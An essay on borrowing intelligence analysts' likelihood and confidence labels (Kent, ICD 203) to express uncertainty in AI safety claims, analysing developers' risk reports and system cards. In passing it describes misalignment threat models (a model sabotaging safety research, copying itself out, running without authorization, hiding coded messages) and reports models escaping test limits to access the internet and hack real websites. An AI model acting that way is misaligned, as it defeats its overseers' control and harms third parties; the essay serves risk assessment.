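# Labeling AI safety claims with likelihood and confidence, as intelligence analysts do

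## Where the two labels came from and what each one says

US intelligence analysts attach two labels to a major judgment, meaning a conclusion drawn from evidence, analysis and assumptions. The likelihood label gives the probability that an event happens or a statement is true. The confidence label, usually high, moderate or low, rates the evidence and reasoning behind the judgment. This standard wording is called estimative language, and Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203) sets the rules for it across the US intelligence agencies. People who assess AI systems also have to report uncertain conclusions to people who will act on them, so the convention may help them too.

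In 2024 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, released a 2019 National Intelligence University paper that contains a made-up judgment with both labels. The analyst writes that Sylvania probably will invade Freedonia tomorrow, then states in a separate sentence that confidence in this judgment is moderate, and gives the reasons. "Probably" means a 55 to 80 percent chance on the current US scale, and "moderate confidence" describes the evidence behind the judgment. Two analysts could both write "probably", one after studying photographs of massed troops and an intercepted order, the other after hearing from a single informant. A general deciding whether to mobilize tonight or wait for more reporting would want to know which evidence the judgment was based on.

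The labels still constrain each other. The same paper calls it nonsensical to pair "almost certainly" with "low confidence", presumably because such a weak basis cannot support such high odds. Analysts still argue over exactly what the confidence label measures.

In AI, the counterpart of a judgment is a safety claim, a statement about what an AI system can do, tends to do or may cause, offered as a reason for a decision such as releasing a model. Developers make these claims in system cards, which they publish with a model and which cover its tested capabilities, behavior and safeguards, and in risk reports, which are periodic assessments of the catastrophic risk from a developer's models and safeguards taken together. For example, "This model cannot carry out a cyberattack without human help" is a safety claim. It is also a judgment in the analysts' sense, because testers can only watch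 the model fail at particular tasks and infer the rest.

### Sherman Kent and the "serious possibility"

The likelihood label is the older one. Its best-known advocate, Sherman Kent, was a member of the Board of National Estimates, which oversaw the drafting of National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs), the formal assessments that the US intelligence agencies issue together. Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) begins with an officer giving a briefing on a photo reconnaissance flight. The officer first points out a new airfield with a 10,000-foot runway, which the camera recorded directly. He says it is "almost certainly" a military airfield, because only military aircraft are on it and the support area resembles those of known bases. Kent puts the likelihood at about 90 percent. The officer then says the country will "probably" lengthen the runways sooner or later, though he has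 almost no evidence for this and the country's leaders may not have decided yet. Kent thought the most important passages in intelligence writing contain far more of these kinds of inference than plain fact, because foreign states guard most closely what others most want to know.

He began working on the wording because of a March 1951 estimate of whether the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia that year. The estimate said that the Kremlin's likely course could not be determined, but that military and propaganda preparations in the satellite states made an attack "a serious possibility". About twenty specialists had worked on the draft, and an interagency committee under the Director of Central Intelligence had approved it.

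A few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Kent what odds the phrase meant. Kent said his own estimate was around 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. This jolted the chairman, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other Board members, all of whom had agreed to the wording, the same question. Their answers ranged from about 20 to 80 to 80 to 20.

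Kent and Max Foster, a lawyer on the Board, found the disagreement inside the Board more disturbing than the State Department's misreading. This was the twenty-ninth estimate in the series, and the Board might have spent five months agreeing on words while disagreeing about the odds. The episode is weak evidence because Kent was a party to the dispute, asked only a handful of colleagues after the fact, and published his account more than thirteen years later. But faulty memory can't easily explain a spread from 20 to 80 percent among the people who chose the phrase.

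Kent and Foster began by ruling out "possible" as a way to express odds. Kent wrote that any horse in a ten-horse race may possibly win, even one with three legs, but a bettor has the evidence to quote overwhelming odds against that one. Intelligence analysts often lack such evidence and can report only that an event is neither certain nor impossible. Kent and Foster wanted them to use "possible" only in those cases, without an adjective, to signal that the reader might need a contingency plan. "Serious possibility" broke this rule because the adjective suggested odds without committing the writer to any.

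They wanted a table for everything else. Their first attempt listed eleven expressions with odds for each, but they saw that their data could not support such fine distinctions and that readers would not infer them from the words. They started again from the numbers, with five steps between certainty and impossibility.

| Kent's expression | Odds of happening | Margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
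| Certainty | 100% | none |
| Almost certain | 93% | about 6 either way |
| Probable | 75% | about 12 either way |
| Chances about even | 50% | about 10 either way |
| Probably not | 30% | about 10 either way |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | about 5 either way |
| Impossibility | 0% | none |

The ranges leave gaps (no expression covers 15 percent, for instance), and Kent wanted nothing more exact than five rough categories. But he took care over how readers would understand the lower ones. He explained in a note to them that "unlikely" left about one chance in four that the event would happen. If an estimate called it almost certain that Castro would not try to shoot down a U-2 spy plane, there was still an appreciable chance, perhaps five percent or less, that he would. In a footnote, Kent admitted that he had not solved one problem. A 30 percent chance of something important is highly significant,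 but an analyst who follows the table and writes "improbable" will sound more dismissive than he means to. Kent's only advice was to use a few more words. Anyone reporting a 30 percent chance that a safeguard fails will have the same problem.

### Poets, mathematicians and the fate of the table

Some of Kent's colleagues liked the table. A few copies went up on the walls of estimates offices, CIA officers showed it to war college audiences, and enthusiasts wanted to print it inside the back cover of every NIE. Others ignored it or laughed at it. The reasoned opposition came from a group Kent called, with some disapproval, the "poets", while he called his own side the "mathematicians".

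The poets held that a writer on speculative matters can hope to convey only a general sense of what he means. One of them told Kent that he was using artificial definitions to give language a bogus precision. They also defended particular phrases, such as "may well" in a sentence about what Khrushchev "may well" have had in the back of his mind. Nobody had the evidence to write "probably" there, but the sentence seemed to lose something with a bare "may". Kent replied that it lost a hint of odds, which the writer wanted to convey without committing to it.

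He had no such answer to the problem of readers. He thought there were probably as many poets among the readers of estimates as among the writers, and that these readers would miss an exact meaning however carefully the author had fixed it. "I realize the truth in the above; I am not reconciled; I deplore it," he wrote. The objection applies to any scale of probability words, because a definition conveys the writer's meaning only if the reader follows it too.

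Practical problems would have stopped the table even without the poets' opposition. Kent conceded that limiting writers to five expressions would have restricted their prose intolerably, so he allowed synonyms, and these multiplied. "We believe" came to mean "probable", and later "we doubt" came to mean "probably not". Combining expressions also caused confusion. Read literally, "we believe it likely" means 75 percent of 75 percent, or about 56 percent, when the writer only wanted to sound modest. Kent would have ruled that only "likely" expressed the odds.

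Kent had no authority to impose rules, though. No drafter could tell the Director of Central Intelligence that a revision he had just written was not permissible. The people who wanted precise terms also disagreed about how to use them. Photo-interpreters used "possible" roughly where Kent would have put "probable", and "probable" where he would have put "almost certain". Foster, his one solid ally, left early. Kent gave up on an agreed vocabulary and on printing the chart in every NIE, and turned to what he called guerrilla strategy, pestering colleagues and winning over a few. His lack of authority contributed at least as much to the failure as the merits of the poets' case did.

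### How confidence levels arrived

Kent's essay has no second label for confidence, but it describes cases that needed one. His briefing officer had strong circumstantial evidence that the airfield was military and almost none about the runways, yet he could express both judgments only as odds. Kent also described customers who demanded estimates that nobody could make, such as the number and performance of Chinese long-range missiles years ahead, and who threatened to ask people who knew less. The estimators usually gave in, but they avoided the word "estimate" and called the contents assumptions for planning. One set of tables showed how another state might divide a future stockpile of fissile material among weapons it had not yet built. The estimators overprinted the tables in red with a warning against using them without the accompanying caveats, and this warning served part of the purpose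 that a statement of low confidence serves now.

According to the paper that ODNI released, intelligence writing took the word "confidence" from statistics. In the 1950s and 1960s analysts applied it mainly to margins of error around estimated numbers, such as Soviet production figures. For three decades after that the agencies used it only now and then. In 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency briefly tried rating judgments with percentages and sources with letters. In 1984, after a contentious estimate on Soviet chemical weapons, an interagency committee drew up a "Confidence Level Table" that matched likelihood phrases to ranges of probability, so the two ideas were already being mixed long before anyone wrote a rule about them.

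Explicit confidence levels became more common between 2000 and 2002, but still lacked clear definitions. The October 2002 NIE on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction was one of the estimates that used them without explaining the terms. The United States invaded Iraq the following year, and the search for the weapons found nothing. When a confidence level has no criteria, readers learn how sure the analysts are but can't check what their confidence is based on. The Iraq estimate made that a public problem, although clear definitions alone would not have corrected the analysis.

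Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 in response to the Iraq estimate and the attacks of September 11, 2001. The act required someone to evaluate whether the agencies' products "properly caveat and express uncertainties or confidence in analytic judgments". The wording left open whether uncertainty and confidence were two things or one. The National Intelligence Council, which produces the NIEs, responded by adding a text box headed "What We Mean When We Say" to all its products. The box listed the likelihood and confidence terms in use and the criteria for each, much like the list Kent's enthusiasts had wanted inside the back cover.

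The first version of ICD 203 followed in June 2007. Analysts now had to give their level of confidence in a judgment, explain the basis for it, and connect it to information gaps and contrary reporting. The directive did not define the levels, so the agencies wrote their own guidance. Most settled on high, moderate and low, and all gave most weight to the quality of the sources. Some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the chance that an adversary was using deception.

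Senior readers were confused, especially when one sentence contained both a likelihood and a confidence level. In 2013 Robert Cardillo, then a deputy director of national intelligence, issued guidance that separated the probability of an event from the analyst's degree of conviction, which he said mainly reflected trust in the sources. He directed that the Council's products and material for the President's Daily Brief put the two in separate statements, and he promised to make this the standard for all agencies, which happened with the 2015 revision of the directive.

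### The rule on uncertainty in ICD 203

James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, signed ODNI's *Analytic Standards*, the current ICD 203, on January 2, 2015. One of its nine analytic tradecraft standards covers uncertainty. Under that standard, analysts should state how uncertain each major judgment is and why, covering both how likely the event is and how confident they are in the basis for the judgment. They must choose their likelihood terms from one of two parallel sets.

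| Probability | First set of terms | Second set of terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

The directive strongly discourages mixing terms from the two sets, and a product that does mix them must carry a disclaimer that the terms express the same assessment of probability. Unlike Kent's steps, these bands leave no gaps between 1 and 99 percent, though adjacent bands share an endpoint, so a judgment of exactly 20 percent fits two of them. Some terms have also changed meaning since 1964. Kent counted "highly probable" as a synonym of "almost certain", at roughly 87 to 99 percent, but it now means 80 to 95 percent. His reserved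 word "possible" appears in neither set, so an analyst who cannot put odds on an event has no official term for saying so. The directive also warns analysts not to avoid difficult judgments for fear of being wrong.

ICD 203 treats confidence much more loosely than likelihood. Under the directive, confidence may be based on the logic and evidence behind the judgment, including the quantity and quality of the source material, and on the analysts' understanding of the topic. The directive provides no confidence scale and does not define high, moderate or low; "high confidence" appears once, as an example. A product does not have to use confidence levels, as long as the analyst accounts for the uncertainty in some way. An organization that copied ICD 203 word for word would therefore have a complete likelihood scale but would still need to write its own criteria for confidence.

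In either case, analysts should explain what causes the uncertainty: the type, age and amount of the information, gaps in knowledge, or the nature of the issue itself. They should also show how far the judgment depends on assumptions and, where appropriate, name indicators that would raise or lower the uncertainty. For the Sylvania judgment, an analyst might write that the photographs are two days old, that the judgment assumes the troops are not on exercise, and that fuel trucks moving to the border would change the assessment. A reader who distrusts the word "moderate" can use these details to assess the judgment directly. The requirement to give them is arguably the most useful part of the rule for anyone outside intelligence.

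The last element is that an analyst must not put a confidence level in the same sentence as a degree of likelihood. "We have moderate confidence that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia" breaks this rule, unlike the two-sentence version at the start of this section. The only reason given is to avoid confusion. The problem resembles the one Kent found in "we believe it likely", because a reader who sees two expressions of doubt in one sentence may merge them into a single, lower probability that the analyst didn't intend.

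### Whether the directive still stands

ICD 203 was still in force in 2026, as far as the public record shows. ODNI has made two technical amendments since 2015, neither of which concerned the rule on uncertainty. One put ODNI's analytic ombuds, the official who hears complaints about bias or politicization, at the head of a network of such officials across the agencies. Its signature page is dated January 21, 2022, which must be a mistake, since the amendment cites a memorandum from August 2022. The other requires agency heads to give analysts annual training in the standards.

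In December 2025 Congress added to the training and oversight around the directive without changing its text. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), which includes that year's intelligence act, provides for an annual survey of analytic objectivity. It also makes the training a stand-alone course that must cover how to report breaches of ICD 203 "or any successor directive".

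ICD 203 appears to be still in force, though it may be replaced. ODNI's official list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still included it in April 2026, with a notice that all such policies were under review for compliance with "Executive direction". ODNI's archived copy from July has the same entry and notice. An independent list from the Federation of American Scientists, FAS's *Intelligence Community Directives*, shows no replacement, but this is weak evidence because the list also omits the technical amendments. Better evidence comes from the Defense Intelligence Agency's October 2026 guidance on judging a combatant's will to fight. ExecutiveGov's *DIA Issues 'Will to Fight' Analytic Guidance* reports that the guidance directs analysts to follow ICD 203.

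The larger change under discussion is Section 603 of S. 4615, an intelligence bill for fiscal year 2027 before the U.S. Congress, which would turn the standards into law. It would require analysts to explain both likelihood and confidence, and to take their likelihood terms from ICD 203. Most products would also need a section explaining their tradecraft, with exceptions for those under 300 words and for the President's Daily Brief. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes the section as codifying the directive, which is slightly too strong because the bill leaves out the ban on putting both labels in one sentence. The Director of National Intelligence could probably keep the ban as guidance, since the bill lets agency heads expand on the standards if they do not contradict them.

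The previous year's intelligence act passed as part of the defense authorization act. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported that, as of November 17, 2026, Congress had not yet passed the defense act for 2027 and the act's prospects were uncertain.

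## How AI safety documents express uncertainty now

ICD 203 does not apply to AI developers, who choose their own words for uncertainty. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is a useful case because it has rated the same few risks repeatedly since 2025, so readers can compare its wording across documents. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) was the first under the current version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for catastrophic risks. The report covers all of Anthropic's models, including those that only its staff use, and gives each of four risks an overall rating.

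| Risk | What could happen | Rating, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | A model uses its access inside an organization to tamper with systems or decisions, which makes a later catastrophe more likely | very low but not negligible |
| Automated research | AI speeds up research so much that the balance of power shifts, or AI systems with dangerous goals cause catastrophes | very low |
| Known types of weapon | Individuals or small groups use a model to get chemical or biological weapons | very low but not negligible |
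| Novel weapons | Better-resourced teams create chemical or biological weapons far more damaging than past catastrophes | low risk, but with substantial uncertainty |

Anthropic did not define or quantify these ratings in the summary that presents them, or in the opening of its detailed assessment of sabotage. Readers can't be certain how the four rank. The rating for automated research lacks the phrase "but not negligible", which might mean that Anthropic thought this risk smaller than sabotage, or only that someone worded one cell more cautiously than another. Just below the table, Anthropic wrote that risks "are low for each of our priority threat models", so "low" is both the highest of the four ratings and a general word for all of them. Presumably even "low" is far below the 5 to 20 percent that ICD 203 assigns to "very unlikely", but the wording sets no upper limit.

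The "very low" rating for automated research also omits considerable doubt about the evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, had done so well on most automated tests of AI research that they could no longer show its limits. To argue that the model fell short of a related capability threshold, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought it could become a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic called this case "more tenuous than for any previous model". An intelligence analyst would have expressed that weakness as a confidence level, but Anthropic's table had no place for one. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support the rating.

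### Likelihood, severity and evidence in one rating

A risk rating usually combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. Anthropic partly fixed the severity by rating only catastrophic risks, meaning harms such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems. But none of the eight sabotage pathways it examined would directly cause mass casualties. In one, a model deliberately does poor work on safety research, and in another, it copies itself out of the company's control. Anthropic worried about such events because they could make a later catastrophe much more likely, and a footnote gives a proportional increase of 50 percent or more as an example.

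Suppose the chance of sabotage is 1 percent, and sabotage would raise the chance of a catastrophe from 2 percent to 3. The possibility of sabotage then adds 1 in 10,000 to the chance of a catastrophe, a hundredth of the chance of sabotage itself. Anthropic's full sentence refers to catastrophic outcomes that the model's actions enable, which suggests the smaller figure. But a reader who sees only "sabotage" and "very low" in the table could easily think of the larger one.

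Anthropic also used "very low but not negligible" to rate both what it calls marginal risk and what it calls absolute risk. Marginal risk is what its systems add to the risk from other developers' systems, and absolute risk is what the whole industry would create if every developer had similar models and practices. These can differ a lot, since a developer whose rivals already sell equally dangerous models adds little marginal risk, however large the absolute risk is. Anthropic may well be right about both, but its single rating covers two claims that need different evidence.

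The rating also depends on the quality of the evidence. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, described a method that assesses separately whether the model would attempt a harmful action and whether the attempt would succeed, then combines the two assessments. The first assessment considered both the model's observed behavior and Anthropic's "confidence in the reliability and completeness of these observations", so weaker evidence would presumably raise the rating, as worse behavior would. The explanation of the method includes no scale. Anthropic had also changed the harm being rated from "catastrophic outcomes" to "significantly harmful outcomes", so its February and April ratings, both "very low", do not strictly concern the same event.

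The February rating for novel weapons comes closest to paired labels, because it gives a level, "low risk", and qualifies it with "substantial uncertainty". Anthropic also gave a reason for the uncertainty by calling this an "inherently uncertain threat model", and the nature of the issue would be an acceptable explanation under ICD 203. But "substantial uncertainty" is not a confidence level, because it could mean that the evidence is thin, that the probability might lie anywhere in a wide range, or both.

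In running text, Anthropic sometimes gives a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, which ICD 203 forbids. It was "reasonably confident" that a model with Opus 4.6's abilities "would be likely to be detected" if it attempted many acts that strongly suggested sabotage. A reader can't tell whether "reasonably confident" lowers the likelihood or describes the evidence for it. Anthropic also expected "with high probability" that models in the near future "could" cross the threshold for automated research. This forecast is hard to prove wrong, because it could be true even if no model crosses the threshold.

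Other passages express uncertainty much better. Anthropic judged that a model deliberately working badly would be unlikely to more than quadruple the time needed for a particular experiment or safeguard. This claim gives a quantity and a likelihood, and someone could test it. Anthropic also expected that Opus 4.6 does not generally hide coded messages in its output, but admitted expecting this "without direct evidence", so the reader knows how much weight to give the claim.

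Anthropic also graded the reasons for reassurance on each of the eight pathways as strong, moderate or weak, depending on how much each contributed to its overall assurance. These grades are close to a confidence scale, but they apply to single arguments and not to the overall judgment. For the pathway where a model keeps running inside the company without authorization, the summary table lists one moderate factor and one weak one. The overall judgment, "very low but not negligible", doesn't show that this part of the case is weaker than the others.

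### How the wording changed from document to document

Anthropic has rated the risk from misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions, under several names, including "sabotage" in February and "alignment risk" in most of the later system cards. The first ratings are in its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), followed by those in the February report and the April update. Later ratings are in Anthropic (2026) on Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 and the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. The most recent are in the August 2026 Risk Report, which Axios covered in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), and in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

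| Date | Document | Rating of misalignment risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Pilot report | very low, but not completely negligible |
| February 2026 | Risk Report | very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Update on Mythos Preview | very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June 2026 | Card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | very low (corrected from "low" in the summary) |
| June 2026 | Card for Sonnet 5 | very low, though higher than for previous Sonnet models |
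| July 2026 | Card for Opus 5 | very low |
| August 2026 | Risk Report, as Axios reported | low |
| September 2026 | Card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | low |

In the pilot report, Anthropic gave a risk rating and wrote in a separate statement that it was "moderately confident", which is close to the form that ICD 203 requires. Most of the later ratings lack such a statement.

From April on, Anthropic often added a comparison to the rating. "Higher than for previous models" usefully shows the direction of change, but the models used for comparison vary. For Sonnet 5, Anthropic compared the risk only with earlier Sonnet models, a less capable line than its largest models. For Opus 5, the card's summary gives the rating as "very low" with no comparison, while *Claude Opus 5*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a longer version in which the risk is higher than for models released before Mythos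 Preview. None of these comparisons shows how much the risk differs. Readers do not know the upper limit of "very low", so the risk could rise several times over without any change in the rating.

Anthropic itself has confused adjacent ratings. On June 25 it corrected the summary of the card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which had rated the alignment risk "low" when the detailed section rated it "very low". Seven weeks later the same one-word difference made headlines. Only someone who compared the two sections could have noticed the mistake in the summary. If the ratings had come with numbers, a reader of the summary alone might have asked why the figure had jumped.

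The Opus 5 card calls the risk from known types of weapon "low but still not negligible" and refers readers to Anthropic's most recent Risk Report for the reasons. February's table rated it "very low but not negligible". The passage in the card does not present this as a change, so Anthropic may have raised its estimate or may only have used "low" loosely enough to include "very low". Under ICD 203, an analyst who replaced "very unlikely" with "unlikely" would have moved the judgment to the next probability band, even if he didn't mean to.

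### The move from "very low" to "low"

The August report covers events up to July 15, 2026. By the time Anthropic published it, the company had learned that its models had gone beyond their set limits during cybersecurity tests. Mowshowitz (thezvi) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that models in one evaluation had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and that they hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic cited incidents of this kind when it raised its rating of misalignment risk to "low".

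Anthropic wrote that its arguments "likely still support" the old rating of "very low", as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported. According to the text that Mowshowitz quotes, the claims imply a very low risk, but Anthropic set the rating at "low" because of "increased uncertainty". An analyst would say that the likelihood supported by the arguments had not changed, but confidence in those arguments had fallen. Anthropic had only one label for both, so it expressed the lower confidence by raising the risk rating.

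News coverage suggests that some readers took the change as a change in the odds. Axios wrote that the risks were still low, but "not as low" as in the previous report, which sounds like a claim about likelihood. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) treated the earlier rating as a "very low" chance. The Next Web did explain the role of uncertainty, but under a heading about why the misalignment "number" had moved, although the rating was a word. It also wrote that the change reflected uncertainty and not new evidence. That contrast seems wrong, because the incidents were new evidence about how far to trust Anthropic's arguments.

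There is a good argument for what Anthropic did. Doubt about a safety case should often raise the estimated probability of the harm that the case says is unlikely. Suppose a developer is 90 percent sure its safety case is sound, and that the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 if the case is sound and 1 in 100 if it is not. The overall chance is then about 0.11 percent, nearly all of it from the possibility that the case is unsound. If incidents reduce the developer's confidence in the case to 80 percent, the overall chance rises to about 0.21 percent, even though the two underlying estimates stay the same. (These figures are invented, and Anthropic published nothing like them.) Mowshowitz criticized much of the report but agreed on this point, writing that even if he accepted all the claims, he would rate the overall risk "low" because of uncertainty about the model.

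The higher rating was probably reasonable, but the single word doesn't show whether models have become more dangerous or the developer has only become less sure of its evidence. A decision-maker would want to know which, because more dangerous models may need stronger safeguards, while better tests might lower a rating that rose only because of uncertainty. Anthropic gave the reason in its text and again in the summary of the September card, but someone who sees only the rating in a table or headline will miss it.

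In the same report, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "low", up from "very low" in February, though it may have made that change before August. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Anthropic held this rating with less confidence than before. Anthropic stated that loss of confidence separately from the rating, whereas for misalignment it had raised the rating because it was less confident. A reader comparing the two "low" ratings would need to know that the one for misalignment accounts for the added uncertainty and the one for automated research may not.

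### Multiplying words

The August report also contains Anthropic's most formal attempt to build up a rating from parts. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reconstructs it. Anthropic defined risk as the expected total of catastrophic harm from misalignment that its safeguards would not prevent. For misalignment that arises naturally and causes harm along one of the eight pathways, it distinguished three types. Some misalignment is already known. Some could be unknown, severe and pervasive, meaning that it shows up across a wide range of inputs. The remaining type is also unknown and severe, but appears only in particular contexts. The contribution of each type is a product of three terms:

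probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Known misalignment is rated "high" for probability, because Anthropic has seen examples, but "low" for both expected harm and the share unprevented. For unknown pervasive misalignment, the probability is "very low" and the share unprevented is "somewhat low", and the post reports finding no rating for the harm. Anthropic rated the expected harm from the context-dependent type "low", and added in the same claim that it was less confident of this than of its claim about the pervasive type. This is a statement of confidence, but only relative to another claim.

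The same word therefore describes an amount of harm in one place and a fraction in another, and the overall risk is again "low". Multiplying these terms requires knowing roughly what numbers they stand for. For known misalignment, if "high" is close to 1 and "low" means one tenth, on a scale where a full catastrophe counts as 1, the product is about one hundredth of a catastrophe. If "low" means one hundredth, the product is about one ten-thousandth. The same verbal argument fits both results, but a safety team would be unlikely to treat them alike. Kent had numbers to multiply when he faced a smaller version of this problem, with writers who combined "we believe" and "likely".

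Adding up risks that are rated in words also causes problems. Anthropic added the risk from unlisted pathways and the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment to the risk from the eight pathways. It rated each of these "low". Mowshowitz pointed out that the rating for engineered misalignment alone makes the overall risk at least "low", since a total can't be smaller than one of its parts. If so, the overall rating could not have been "very low" in the August scheme even without the incidents, and Anthropic didn't need to cite increased uncertainty to reach "low". This may only be loose drafting, but a numerical range for each term would have exposed the problem before publication.

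Vague terms also weaken criticism. Mowshowitz rejected Anthropic's claim that safeguards were "somewhat likely" to limit the harm from unknown pervasive misalignment, arguing that Anthropic would probably not have noticed the misalignment. He then conceded that "somewhat likely" is "not that likely", so it is unclear how much he and Anthropic disagree about the odds.

The best wording in the recent documents is fairly plain. In the September card, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 falls short of its threshold for novel weapons, which concerns whether a model could replace rare experts. The next sentence begins, "We hold this judgment with some uncertainty". The judgment and the doubt about it are in separate sentences, as ICD 203 requires, though "some" is not a defined level. In the same summary, Anthropic called one test result "inconclusive" and explained that the test appeared too easy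 for the model and used simulated people as its targets. It also described the model's skill at covert tasks as "weak evidence" that monitoring it may be harder. Both terms are informal confidence labels.

### Scales and status notes outside the developers

A large panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio writes the International AI Safety Report for governments. Because the report has to summarize the views of a whole field, it often deals with likelihood by reporting disagreement. In the first full edition, from January 2025, the panel wrote that some experts considered a loss of control over AI implausible, others considered it likely, and others thought the likelihood was modest but the harm severe enough to deserve attention. Neither that edition nor the 2026 one appears to tie its likelihood words to a numerical scale. Reporting the range of views is more honest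 than averaging them, but readers can't tell whether the experts weighed the same evidence differently or had seen different evidence.

The clearest use of an intelligence scale on an AI question comes from an intelligence body, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. In *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (2024), the centre judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the following two years. The assessment includes the PHIA yardstick, the UK government's scale of probability words, which defines "almost certainly" as 95 percent or more. The centre also saw a "realistic possibility" that highly capable states hold enough malware to train a model that could write code to evade security filters. That phrase sounds like the "serious possibility" of 1951, and many readers would probably guess too low a probability, but the yardstick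 puts it just below even odds.

The yardstick covers only likelihood. A confidence level would be especially useful to outsiders, because the centre draws partly on classified intelligence that they can't inspect. Readers of an AI developer's risk report are similarly unable to check all the evidence when the developer redacts parts of it for security reasons.

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist who writes often about AI, borrowed more directly from intelligence practice. Each of his longer essays carries a confidence tag, on a scale from "certain" through "likely" and "possible" to "impossible". He adapted the terms from a list Rachel Kesselman drew up in her 2008 thesis on the language of National Intelligence Estimates. He says the tag covers both how well supported an essay is and how likely its main ideas are to be right. It therefore combines two judgments that ICD 203 separates,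 and uses likelihood words for both. Because each tag applies to a whole essay, it also doesn't show which claims are well supported and which are guesses.

Many writers on LessWrong open a post with a line headed "epistemic status". The line has no fixed vocabulary. One writer may give a probability, another may explain that she wrote the post in an afternoon, and a third may only warn that the post is speculative. Readers can't count or compare notes that vary this much. But they learn more from "I work in this field but have not checked the figures" than from an organization's undefined "moderate confidence".

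*Reasoning Transparency* (2017), which Luke Muehlhauser wrote for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, turns this habit into advice. Muehlhauser asked writers to begin with a summary of their conclusions, show which considerations matter most to them, and state their confidence in each major claim and the kind of support they have for it. That support might be a careful reading of studies the writer is qualified to judge, a quick skim of some abstracts, a conversation with an expert or a general impression. His advice resembles the ICD 203 standard on explaining sources and assumptions, but it suits writers without an agency's backing. He did not require a fixed scale, so writers can admit to weak support without first deciding whether to call it "low" or "moderate".

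## Stating a claim so that it can be labeled

A likelihood or a confidence level is useful only if readers know exactly what it applies to. Two people who accept that "there is a 10 percent chance that the model is dangerous" may have different dangers in mind. Before anyone can label a claim, it has to name an event or a fact, the system involved, the conditions and a date. For an AI model, the system includes the version and any tools attached to it, and the conditions include whether its safeguards are on. These details can change the answer. For example, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the hacking results for GPT-6 Astra reflect the access that the company planned to give people doing defensive security work, and that the default version is more restricted.

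A claim is definite enough to label if an all-knowing outsider could say whether it is true without asking the author what it means. She would know everything that has happened or will happen, including the result of any experiment that anyone could run. Forecasters call this the clairvoyance test. ODNI's standards contain a weaker version, under which analysts should address the likelihood, timing and nature of an outcome so that their meaning is clear enough for someone to check the judgment "when all necessary information is available".

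Even careful definitions can fail this test. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for capabilities that could cause severe harm, describes two ways for a model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. In one, the model works without human help to find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them. In the other, it plans and carries out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal. The outsider could know every system that Astra can break into and still not know how many counts as "many". A commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the level below Critical "pretty vague" for cybersecurity. Some vagueness is tolerable if it would not affect the decision, but a developer whose model breaks into three systems needs to know whether that counts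 as many.

### Sorting claims by what anyone can know

In Kent's essay, the briefing officer made three kinds of statements about the airfield. The runway's length was a known fact. The airfield's military purpose was knowable, but the officer did not know it. The future of the runways may not yet have been knowable to anyone. AI safety claims fit these categories fairly well.

| Safety claim | Kent's kind of statement | Likelihood? | Confidence level? |
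|---|---|---|---|
| Measured test result | Known fact | No | No, but describe the test |
| The model lacks a capability | Knowable but not known | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation of why a model did something | Knowable but not known | Yes, once the writer names the alternatives | Yes |
| Forecast of harm | Not yet knowable | Yes, if the evidence supports any odds | Yes |

Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks that use known flaws, is a measured result and doesn't need a label such as "very likely". The claim that Astra is skilled at writing such attacks is a judgment based on that score, so it needs both a likelihood and a confidence label. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Such contamination would weaken the inference about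 skill without making the score itself less certain. Similarly, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in OpenAI's own set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help. That figure is measured, but the claim that real attackers would fail about as often is an estimate.

Whether a model lacks a capability is a present fact, but testers have to infer it. OpenAI treats any one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since people may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. In a claim about a missing capability, the likelihood is the chance that someone could get the model to do the task under stated conditions, and the confidence level should reflect how hard the testers tried to do so.

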